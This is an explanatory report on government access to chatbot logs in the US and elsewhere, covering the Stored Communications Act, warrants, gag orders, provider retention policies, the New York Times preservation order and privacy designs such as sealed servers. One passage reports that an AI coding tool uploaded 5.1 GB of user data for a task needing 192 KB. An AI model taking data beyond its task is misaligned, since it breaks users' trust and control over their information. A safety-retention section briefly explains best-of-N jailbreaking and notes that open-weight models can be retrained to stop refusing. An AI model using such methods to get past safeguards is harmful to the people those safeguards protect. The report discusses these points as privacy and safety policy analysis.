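# Government access to chatbot conversation logs in the United States, the European Union, Russia and China

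## What is in a chatbot conversation log, and how can a government reach it?

A chatbot is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. People use chatbots to write code and draft letters, and many also discuss their symptoms, debts, marriages and political doubts with them. The company that runs the chatbot, called the provider, usually stores these exchanges on its own servers as a conversation log, which contains the user's prompts and uploaded files, the chatbot's replies, and related account and technical data. Police and intelligence agencies that want to know what someone asked or planned can therefore go to the provider instead of that person.

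American investigators already use search warrants to seek chatbot data. Pfefferkorn's *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* describes a warrant that Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, obtained for data held by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and another that the FBI served on xAI for a suspect's prompts to its chatbot, Grok. A very large number of people have chatbot logs. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the beginning of December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. The count comes from OpenAI and excludes people who use only rival products.

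### One prompt on its way to the server

In a hypothetical case, a hospital nurse tells ChatGPT on her phone that her ward is hiding infections from the regulator. She attaches a photograph of an internal memo and asks whether she could give it to a journalist without losing her licence.

With each question, her phone also sends her IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time, and some technical settings. OpenAI records the device's name, operating system and identifiers, and uses the IP address to estimate roughly where she is. It also has her GPS position if she has chosen to share it. It can add the name, contact details and date of birth she gave when she signed up and, if she pays, her payment information and past transactions. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists all of this, along with the contacts a user uploads if she connects her phone's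 address book, including people who have never used ChatGPT.

The log also contains the conversation itself, including the nurse's text and photograph and the chatbot's reply. A voice recording or video would be logged too. OpenAI says that what it hands over under a warrant includes "text or files input or output", a phrase that Stanford's Center for Internet and Society highlighted in its analysis of the OpenAI warrant (Stanford CIS, 2025). According to OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT*, the conversation stays in the nurse's account until she deletes it, and can stay on OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days after that, or longer for security or legal reasons. If she had used a ChatGPT account that belonged to the hospital, its administrators could also have read the conversation.

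### Memory and inferences

ChatGPT's Memory feature carries details from one conversation into the next. The user asks it to keep some details, and the software selects others as useful context. After this exchange, the nurse's account might hold a note that she works on a particular ward and fears for her licence. OpenAI stores saved memories separately from the chat history, so the note can remain after she deletes the original chat. She can open a summary of what the feature holds about her, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details, so she cannot rely on it to learn everything an investigator might find.

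Besides prompts and conversation history, AI companies may retain information inferred from a person's interactions, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy, a technologist at the advocacy group CDT. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports that he said this during a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, academics and civil society groups.

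OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, can build up "browser memories" for users who opt in. Examples in OpenAI's guide to the browser include a record that the user regularly visits two specialist tea sites and another that the user is planning a trip to Big Sur. On its Free and Go plans, OpenAI also collects a history of the advertisements that a user views or engages with, and it may estimate a user's age.

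OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about people, but it warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if the user shared it. A diagnosis or a political opinion probably enters the log more often because the user shared it than through inference.

### Agents and the material nobody typed

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with some independence, using whatever accounts and applications the user connects to it. Agents add a new category of data to the log, which is material from those accounts and applications. Suppose the nurse connects her Gmail account and asks ChatGPT to find the message in which her manager first mentioned the memo. The conversation keeps whatever ChatGPT retrieved from her mailbox, even if she disconnects Gmail the next day and ChatGPT loses access to new mail. A second company now holds part of her mailbox,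 including some of the writing of her manager, who may never have used a chatbot.

Email is only one possible source. O'Shaughnessy pointed out that tools connected to workplace messaging or a web browser may have access to private communications, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and that users may not know how much a tool can access.

The newest agents also work when nobody is prompting them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots" as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says they can, for example, catch an unexpected rise in an internet bill, or notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has become cheaper and prepare a refund request. To do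 this, an agent needs to see some of the user's bills and purchases. For government access, how much of that data OpenAI stores, and for how long, matters much more than how much the agent can see while working.

### Content and non-content data

Lawyers divide a log into content and non-content data. Content data includes prompts, files and replies, such as the nurse's question about the journalist. Non-content data is information about the account or its use, such as the fact that her account connected from the hospital's network at ten past eleven one night. American practice protects content more strongly, but non-content data can still harm the user. An investigator looking for the source of a leak might need only the time, the network and the name on the account.

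The division comes from older technologies, but Pfefferkorn argues that a prompt is still a communication even though no person receives it. The Stored Communications Act (SCA), the 1986 US statute that governs when providers may or must disclose stored communications, treats any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication as contents. She cites two specialists in surveillance law, Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the legislative history that a communication doesn't require a second human being. She adds that American courts have accepted for over 20 years that a browser exchanging data with a website is communicating electronically, and that they have counted search queries and web form entries as contents. On her reading, the chatbot's reply qualifies as contents as clearly as the prompt does.

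The argument is strong for prompts and replies, and the same reasoning should apply to a saved memory that paraphrases what the user said. It is less clear whether it applies to a profile of advertising interests that the provider compiles from clicks.

### How a chat log differs from other evidence

A search engine might have recorded the nurse's query "whistleblower protection nurse", and an investigator would have had to guess why she typed it. In a chat she explains the situation first, because a fuller explanation gets a better answer. She then asks follow-up questions, such as whether anyone could trace the photograph to her phone and whether it would be safer to post the memo than to email it. An investigator who read the questions in order could see what she knew at each point, what worried her and what she meant to do, with her reasons in her own words. Participants in the Global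 Network Initiative's discussion similarly said that people sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would share through a search engine. According to Pfefferkorn, a model becomes more useful as it draws on more of a user's past, and the provider's log of that person's life becomes more complete.

An email account can hold a record just as long and personal, but people choose their words in an email for a particular reader, who also has a copy. A private chat has no human recipient, so the provider may hold the only full record apart from what the user can open on her own device.

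That also makes a chat log easier to misread, because no correspondent can testify to what the user meant. Novelists ask how to poison people, and parents ask about drugs they have found in a teenager's room. Two people may share an account. Software writes the replies and the saved memories, and OpenAI tells users not to rely on the accuracy of its models' output. A stored line such as "the user plans to leak a document" would be a machine's paraphrase and would deserve less weight than the sentence the nurse typed.

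### Five routes to the log

Police investigate particular crimes and gather evidence that must withstand challenge in court. Foreign intelligence services collect information about other states, groups and people abroad for their own government's use, mostly in secret and usually without planning to use it in a trial. Either kind of agency may obtain a conversation in five ways.

With compelled disclosure, the provider hands over specified data because a legal order requires it. American law has three basic forms:

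- A subpoena is a written demand for records that a prosecutor, a grand jury or an agency can usually issue without a judge's prior approval.
- A court order, in this setting, comes from a judge after the government has set out specific facts suggesting that the records matter to an investigation.
- A search warrant also comes from a judge, who must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and it must describe precisely what the officers may take.

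For users of its American company, OpenAI (2026) accepts any of the three from US authorities for non-content data but requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. The request must specify the records and the period and "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue", and OpenAI supplies only the data that the order covers. It promises to tell the user beforehand, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. An agency that has no order yet can send a preservation request, which officially asks OpenAI not to delete existing data in the meantime. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026. xAI's policy is vaguer. Pfefferkorn quotes it as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

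Compelled disclosure requires the provider's staff to hand over the log, whereas direct access lets the agency draw data through its own connection to the provider's systems, without the provider reviewing each request. Employees may never learn which users the agency looked at, in which case they cannot object, warn anyone or publish a count. Russia's security services have this kind of access to communications through a technical system called SORM.

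Providers also disclose data without any order. They may do so in an emergency, when they believe that someone is at risk of death or serious injury and that the data could help. OpenAI asks the agency to explain the emergency, why there is no time to obtain legal process and how the data would avert the harm. Companies also sometimes share data that no agency has requested, and the user may be unknown to the authorities. OpenAI monitors content for misuse, and its privacy policy allows it to share data with authorities if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law.

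A government agency may be able to buy information that it would otherwise have to demand. Data brokers collect personal information from apps, advertisers and other businesses and sell it. OpenAI does not name brokers among the recipients of its data, but it does share limited information with selected marketing partners. When a user passes information to an outside search or shopping service through ChatGPT, that service's own terms apply. OpenAI's insistence on a warrant protects only the copy that OpenAI holds.

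The last route bypasses the provider. Officers who seize and unlock a phone or laptop can open the app and read the chat history. Deleted chats disappear from the user's view at once, so officers may miss some that OpenAI still has. They may also find photographs, text messages and contacts on the device that the provider couldn't supply.

### What is kept, and what leads to a person

A provider can disclose only what it has stored, and a record is of little use to investigators who cannot tell whose it is. O'Shaughnessy wrote that governments can obtain the data an AI agent reaches only if the company retains it in a form it can link to a particular user. Design decisions settle much of this before any government request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide says that, to create browser memories, OpenAI summarises web pages on its servers, applies filters meant to keep out medical and financial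 records, and deletes the page contents immediately afterwards. A later warrant could reach the remembered facts but not the pages. When someone uses the browser's incognito mode without signing in, OpenAI keeps the chats for 30 days, separate from any account. Investigators would need some other clue to tie those chats to a name.

These conditions hinder direct access less, because an agency with its own connection may be able to copy messages before the provider deletes them.

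Investigators can also start from the words and look for the person who typed them. The warrant for OpenAI's data arose from a child safety investigation in which an anonymous suspect had told an undercover officer about prompts he had given ChatGPT, and investigators wanted his name. This is a reverse prompt search, a demand to identify the users who typed a given prompt. The warrant sought a single account, and Abdalla describes it as appropriately scoped. Pfefferkorn infers, however, that if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably return a list of everyone who entered that prompt. In the nurse's case, an agency that had only a distinctive phrase from the leaked memo could then ask who had ever pasted it into a chatbot.

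A provider can change what data a government can obtain from it, as Google did with location data. Police used geofence warrants to demand data on every device near a given place at a given time. After Google began to comply, these grew to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer geofence warrants. A chatbot provider would find this harder to do, because stored conversations also help it to personalise answers, improve accuracy and detect misuse.

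## How long do providers keep conversations, and can they avoid holding them?

Most chatbot providers keep a conversation for as long as the user leaves it in the account. If the nurse never deletes her questions about the memo, the government could still obtain them from OpenAI with a warrant five years from now. OpenAI's limit for removing deleted chats is 30 days, and several of its rivals have the same limit. All of these companies make exceptions that let them keep some deleted chats longer, in some cases for years.

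### What the policies promise

OpenAI's limit also covers deleted memories and accounts, and Temporary Chats, which never appear in the user's history. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lets the company keep material longer, with no stated upper limit, if it has banned the content or the account, or if a subpoena or other legal duty requires it. OpenAI also does not retrieve conversations that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. The May 2026 version of its US policy had the same rules. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the current US version to 10 September.

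Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes more exact figures. Its *How long do you store my data?* allows up to five years for de-identified copies of chats that users have let it use for training, two years for chats that its automated systems flag as violations, and seven years for the scores those systems assign. In 2033, Anthropic could therefore still hold a score showing that its software had judged a 2026 chat to break the rules, years after deleting the chat. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) describes a version in force from 8 July, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a further change on 12 September.

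Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. These limits don't apply to chats that a human reviewer has examined, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google keeps those for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. It disconnects them from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, so an investigator searching by name might not find them. But a chat as detailed as the nurse's could still identify its author. Gemini's temporary chats last 72 hours. Claude's incognito chats stay for at least 30 days, according to TechYes' *Meta ai incognito chats* (2026).

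xAI now calls itself SpaceXSI. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), deleted material and Private Chats may take up to 30 days to disappear, "except as required by law". A May 2026 clause in ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days* added exceptions for compliance and safety. The privacy policy has since changed, and ConductAtlas' *Right to access, correct, update or delete data* (2026) gives 11 October as its present date.

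DeepSeek keeps prompts for as long as the account exists, stores them in China and sets no deadline for erasing a chat once the user deletes it (DeepSeek, 2026). Meta sets no single retention period either. Meta's *Privacy Matters* (2023) announced a "/reset-ai" command for deleting what a user has told the chatbot, and the Meta AI app now has a setting that deletes every chat.

| Chatbot and date of terms | Default period | After the user deletes | Training and safety copies | Where stored or processed | Business option |
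|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: OpenAI, 24 August 2026 (Europe); 10 September 2026 (US) | Until deleted; Temporary Chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No fixed limit | US and other countries | Administrators set the period; zero retention for some API customers |
| Claude: Anthropic, 8 July 2026, changed 12 September | Until deleted | Up to 30 days | Training 5 years; flagged chats 2 years; scores 7 years | US and other countries | Zero retention by agreement, with limits for the newest models |
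| Gemini: Google, 29 June 2026 | 18 months; temporary chats 72 hours | No figure in the Gemini notice | Reviewed chats up to 3 years | Several countries | Separate terms for work accounts |
| Meta AI: Meta, guidance of September 2023 | No fixed period | No fixed period | No fixed period | US and other countries | None in that guidance |
| Grok: SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | Until deleted; Private Chats up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal or safety reasons | US | Zero-retention API |
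| DeepSeek: DeepSeek, 10 February 2026 | While the account exists | No fixed period | As long as necessary | China | Developers set their own policies |

Russian law can impose a minimum storage period whatever a company promises, so the Russian assistants Alice (from Yandex) and GigaChat (from Sber) do not fit this comparison well. The law also requires companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases in Russia.

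### Zero data retention

Some business customers can get zero data retention, which means the provider processes a prompt and returns the answer without logging either. They usually get it through an API, a connection that lets their own software use the model. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives 30 days as the normal limit for API data without such an agreement. On Amazon's Bedrock, which resells models from several developers, the equivalent setting also prevents Amazon from sharing the data with the model's developer, according to AWS's *Data retention*.

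SpaceXSI (2026) requires business customers to send personal data only through its zero-retention API, and treats any other route as a material breach of contract. The company notes in its terms that it would then hold no user content to give to a government authority. But if the nurse's hospital built its own assistant on this API and kept the transcripts, investigators would take their warrant to the hospital.

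Customers also have to trust the provider, because they cannot see its servers. In one test, Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding tool, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company promised to delete the data it had collected, but Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) found it unclear how customers could confirm the deletion.

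### The New York Times case

A court can also order a provider to keep conversations it had promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had infringed copyright by using the newspaper's articles. The Times and other plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence, partly to look for people using the chatbot to get round the paywall. In May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling pre-trial disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted.

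From then on, when a user deleted a chat, it disappeared from view but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate store. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention customers, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Ordinary users, who had no part in the lawsuit, therefore lost deletion rights that large organisations with the right contract kept.

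The duty ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI said in an update that October that it would keep limited user data from April to September 2025 because the Times still wanted it. This data excluded conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI restricted access to a small legal and security team, and at that time had not given the data to the Times or the court. Its later account of the case, which runs to October 2026, does not mention deleting the data.

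A second dispute concerned conversations that the plaintiffs could read. The plaintiffs first asked for 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI had drawn these at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. The chats predated the preservation order, so most were probably still stored simply because nobody had deleted them.

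OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs and hand over only those, but Wang rejected the idea, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In December she refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she held OpenAI had not shown a risk to users, since it would de-identify the logs and a protective order limited their use. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the documents, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

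OpenAI complied. It ran the logs through software intended to remove or mask personal details, and set access controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant material. Masking protects free text imperfectly. If a chat like the nurse's had been in the sample, the software could have removed her name but left in the ward, the infections and the memo.

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The copyright case continues. The court dismissed some claims in August 2026, and outside groups have since filed briefs on whether training an AI model counts as fair use.

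The plaintiffs here were newspapers, but chats that a company keeps for a civil lawsuit could also help the police. OpenAI uses the retained chats only to meet its legal obligations, which would include complying with a valid search warrant. Other providers warn users of the same possibility. The May 2026 Grok policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, gives a court order as an example of a reason to keep information beyond the usual period.

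### Preservation requests

American investigators do not need a judge's approval to stop a provider from deleting records. A preservation request under the Stored Communications Act is binding and requires the provider to keep the records for 90 days. A renewed request extends this by another 90 days.

Suppose the nurse deletes her conversation on 1 March and the FBI sends a request on 20 March, while OpenAI still has a copy. OpenAI must keep that copy until 18 June, or until 16 September if the FBI renews the request. The agents still need a warrant to read it. If the FBI waits until May to send the request, OpenAI may have nothing left to preserve. The request covers only records that already exist, so OpenAI doesn't have to save what she types later.

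The statute does not require the government to have grounds for copying someone's account in this way. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argues that it should need them, because the copying is itself a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches and seizures.

### Keeping more for safety

Providers also have their own reasons to keep conversations. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, be kept for 30 days, including those of business customers who had negotiated zero retention. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their chats.

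Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, each of which may look harmless by itself, in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also show up only when software compares many exchanges. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the retained material. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the material after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

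The argument is serious, since a filter that examines one prompt at a time would miss these patterns. But the rule also made a month of material available to investigators, who previously had none, and internal access controls do not protect that material from a warrant.

After business customers objected, Anthropic partly retreated and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* quotes the company's claim that this offers the same privacy as zero retention. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes the November 2026 models Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, still sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention while Anthropic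 phases in the new system.

Moving the data would change who receives the warrant, but the data would still exist, and a customer that previously kept no transcripts might now hold them.

### Models that run on the device

With an on-device chatbot, the provider never receives the conversation. The model runs on the user's phone or computer, and the history is stored there. Apple and Google build small models into recent phones. People with more powerful computers can run open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. DeepSeek has released several, so someone can use a DeepSeek model without sending any of their conversations to China.

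Officers who seize and unlock the device can still read whatever it has saved. A cloud backup may also copy conversations off the device, and an assistant that searches the web must send the query elsewhere. Models that run on a phone are weaker than the best server models, so some assistants pass difficult requests to a server, and users may not notice which ones.

The provider can no longer see any misuse. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it cannot spot a suspicious series of requests or close an account. Users can also train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

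A government could try to make the provider send out an update that secretly copies prompts. It is unclear whether an American court could order this. In 2016 a judge told Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple fought the order, and the Justice Department dropped the case after it found another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided the point. An update order would do little about an open-weight model that somebody runs offline.

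### Histories that only the user can unlock

Providers can also store conversations in a form they cannot read. Lumo, a chatbot from the Swiss company Proton, does this with saved chats. Each prompt travels over an encrypted connection to the server, which decrypts it because an ordinary model cannot work on encrypted text. Once the model has answered, the system encrypts the exchange so that only a secret key on the user's device can open it, and discards the readable version. When the user returns, the device downloads the history and decrypts it.

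A warrant for last month's chats would then produce encrypted text, along with any account details, payment records and IP addresses that the provider keeps. But the server still has each prompt in readable form while processing it. In 2020 a court in Cologne ordered Tutanota, a German encrypted email company, to copy one suspect's incoming unencrypted emails before encrypting them. Tutanota could not open the older messages. A similar order against a chatbot provider would expose everything the user typed from then on, but not earlier chats.

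Abuse detection is similarly limited, because the provider can check each prompt as it arrives but cannot go back over a month of conversations for the patterns that worry Anthropic. A user who loses the key and has no means of recovery also loses the history.

### Sealed servers

The most ambitious design tries to close the gap during processing. It relies on servers that hide their working memory even from the company that runs them, and on a check that the user's device makes before it sends anything. In outline:

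1. The provider publishes a digital fingerprint of the server software in a public log that it cannot quietly rewrite.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the log. If they do not match, it refuses to connect.
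4. The device encrypts the prompt so that only the approved software can open it. A relay run by another company can hide the user's IP address from the provider.
5. The model answers inside the protected environment, and the software discards the conversation.

Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. It built the servers around its own chips, removed the remote-access tools that administrators normally use, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. Meta followed in 2025 with Private Processing for WhatsApp, which uses security features in AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Google announced Private AI Compute later that year. Confer, a chatbot from Signal's co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, combines sealed servers with chat histories that only the user can unlock.

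In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, extending the approach to whole conversations. Meta says it cannot access the content of these chats, according to Android Authority's *Meta says its new Incognito AI chats are 'completely private'*. Investigators could serve a warrant on Meta for an ordinary Meta AI chat, but if Incognito Chat works as described, the company would have no transcript to produce.

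TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* points out that users can still copy or screenshot the replies. It also notes that Meta's announcement does not separately state a policy on training or explain how the feature would handle legal holds, which are orders to preserve evidence like the one OpenAI received. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed, with an attack they named Whisper Leak, that someone watching the network could infer the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of encrypted data.

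The hardware can also be breached. In October 2025 academics demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from protected Intel and AMD servers with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which the provider or its cloud host has. The demonstration did not cover Apple's chips.

A provider can run a safety filter inside the sealed environment to refuse requests, but the provider's staff cannot read the conversation afterwards or pass it to the police. The sealed software could in principle count suspicious requests and send out only an alert. This would restore some of the provider's ability to detect misuse, but it would also create a reporting channel that a government might later ask the provider to widen.

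A government that wanted the conversations would have to get the provider to change the design. If it ordered the provider to install altered server software, users' devices would reject the new version unless its fingerprint appeared in the public log, where researchers might notice it. A secret order to change the app would probably work better, since a modified app could skip the check or copy the prompt before encrypting it. The main American law on building in wiretap access, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, covers telecommunications carriers. It exempts "information services", which probably include chatbots, though Congress could change that.

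Governments elsewhere have pressed harder for access. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in Britain after the British government secretly demanded access to encrypted data. Russian and Chinese storage requirements could make it illegal to offer a chatbot whose conversations the provider cannot read.

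## What must US police do to obtain a conversation log?

US police normally need a search warrant to read a user's conversation with ChatGPT. The Stored Communications Act requires one for most content, with exceptions that date from the 1980s. The Fourth Amendment probably requires one too, but no appellate court appears to have decided whether it protects chatbot logs.

Congress passed the SCA partly because it doubted that the Constitution would protect data stored with a company. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) quotes a Senate report from the time, which warned that such data "may be subject to no constitutional privacy protection". The Act binds local police as well as federal agents.

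### Two kinds of provider

The SCA applies to two kinds of company. An electronic communication service gives its users "the ability to send or receive wire or electronic communications". A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services". In 1986, a typical communication service was an email carrier, and a typical computing service was a data bureau that processed records for customers such as hospitals.

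A chatbot company carries the nurse's prompt to a server and the reply back to her phone, and it also processes her text and stores the history. For these reasons, Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) argues that chatbot platforms may well belong in both categories. It compares them with Facebook and MySpace, which a federal court in California treated as communication services for unopened messages and as computing services for opened ones. Lawyers on a 2026 conference panel also thought many chatbots fit both definitions, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*.

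The warrant rule protects "contents". Pell and Salgado (2026) argue in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that prompts qualify. Congress knew in 1986 that customers were already uploading data for their own use, to be stored or processed by a computer without being sent to another person. On their reading, Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include those uploads, and a prompt is the same kind of upload.

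Federal investigators seem to agree. In the affidavit for the Homeland Security warrant to OpenAI, the agent cited the SCA's rules for both kinds of provider without saying which kind OpenAI was. Pfefferkorn treats this as a concession that the SCA applies and that agents therefore need a warrant for chats, but she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from his usual template for email.

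### Subpoena, court order or warrant

Section 2703 of the SCA sets out which legal process the government needs for which data.

| Data | In the nurse's log | Minimum process | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic subscriber data | Name, address, IP addresses, times of use, means of payment | Subpoena | That the data is relevant to an investigation; usually no judge checks beforehand |
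| Other non-content records | Device details, account settings | Court order under section 2703(d) | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material |
| Contents | Prompts, the photograph of the memo, replies | Warrant, subject to the old exceptions | Probable cause, and a precise description of what the provider must hand over |

Agents would therefore need only a subpoena to show that the nurse's account connected from the hospital's network on the night of the leak. To read her prompts as she typed them, they would need a wiretap order, which is harder to obtain than a warrant. Some states set stricter rules for their own police. Since 2016, California has required a warrant for most electronic records beyond basic subscriber data.

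The exceptions for content come from the early days of email, when people downloaded their messages and providers soon deleted their own copies, so a message left on a server for more than 180 days looked abandoned. Under some readings of the Act, the government can still use a subpoena or a court order to get content older than that, or content the user has already opened. Both exceptions could fit chatbot logs badly, because the nurse reads each reply within seconds and her chats may sit in her account for years. Pell and Salgado call these rules "the mullet of surveillance law" and propose a single warrant requirement for all content.

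Prosecutors rarely rely on the exceptions now, because a 2010 appeals court decision, discussed below, found them unconstitutional for email, and because the large providers refuse to hand over content without a warrant. A provider with a looser policy could still hand over content without one. xAI's policy, for instance, leaves open whether a subpoena would be enough to obtain prompts.

### Gag orders

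Police serve a warrant for a chat log on the provider, so the user doesn't see it. The SCA doesn't require the government to notify the user when it obtains content with a warrant or when it obtains non-content data. OpenAI may notify the user unless a judge has issued a gag order under section 2705. To issue one, the judge must find reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, lead someone to flee prosecution, destroy evidence or intimidate a witness, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation or delay a trial.

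The Act sets no maximum length for a gag order. In 2017 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to ask for no more than a year except in unusual cases.

While the gag order lasts, only the provider can object. Twitter did so in 2023, after a judge forbade it to tell Donald Trump about a warrant for his account. It argued that the order violated its freedom of speech, but lost on appeal and had to pay a $350,000 fine for handing over the data late. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI has ever fought to lift a gag order, and whether it would challenge a warrant on behalf of a user who could not know about it.

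A user who later learns of the disclosure has few remedies under the SCA. She can sue a provider that broke the Act's rules, but the provider has a defence if it relied in good faith on a warrant or court order. The Act also doesn't let courts exclude evidence merely because the police broke its rules, so a defendant who wants to keep her chats out of a trial has to argue that the police violated the Constitution. Pell and Salgado propose that Congress let courts exclude evidence obtained in violation of the Act.

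### Do the 1986 definitions fit?

The lawyers on the conference panel conceded that a court might decide the SCA does not cover chatbots because of its "technical and outdated definitions". The rule for communication services protects messages in "electronic storage", which the Act defines as temporary storage on the way to delivery or storage for backup. A chat history that the nurse keeps to return to later is not clearly either.

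The remaining rule, for computing services, covers content only if the provider is not authorized to access it for purposes other than storage and processing. OpenAI trains models on consumer chats unless the user opts out, which could put those chats outside the rule. In July 2024 a California appeals court used a similar argument against Snap and Meta, holding that their ability to use customers' messages for their own business took them outside the Act. Pell and Salgado (2024) said in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the ruling upset a decades-old understanding. The state's supreme court agreed to review the ruling. In April 2026, Pfefferkorn (2026) told students in *Intro to the U.S. Legal System, Privacy, Surveillance & Law Enforcement* that California's courts "have been messing this up".

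If a court applied that reasoning to ChatGPT, the SCA would no longer require a warrant for the nurse's chats or stop OpenAI from giving them to the police voluntarily, which it now forbids outside exceptions such as emergencies. But the government could also no longer use the Act to gag providers or to get a warrant from a federal court for data held by a company in another state. Prosecutors therefore have good reasons not to press the objection.

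The broader reading also seems better. Congress covered "processing services" because customers sent data to somebody else's computer to get a result back, much as chatbot users do. Still, *From Prompt to Production* found no reported decision on whether a one-to-one conversation with a chatbot is a protected electronic communication.

### From bank records to email

Since 1967, the Supreme Court has held that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. They usually need a warrant for such a search.

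The main obstacle to constitutional protection for data held by companies is the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), police obtained a man's cancelled cheques and deposit slips from his bank. The Court held that this was not a search, because he had voluntarily given the information to the bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it applied the same reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. If the doctrine applied in full to chatbots, the nurse would have given up her constitutional privacy when she sent her message.

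In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit refused to apply the third-party doctrine to the contents of email. Investigators had used a subpoena and a court order under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to obtain about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider. The court compared the provider to a post office or telephone company, which carries messages without ending the sender's privacy. It held that the government needed a warrant and that the SCA was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed access without one. The emails could still be used as evidence against the businessman because the agents had relied on the statute in good faith. The decision binds only the federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but providers across the country adopted its rule.

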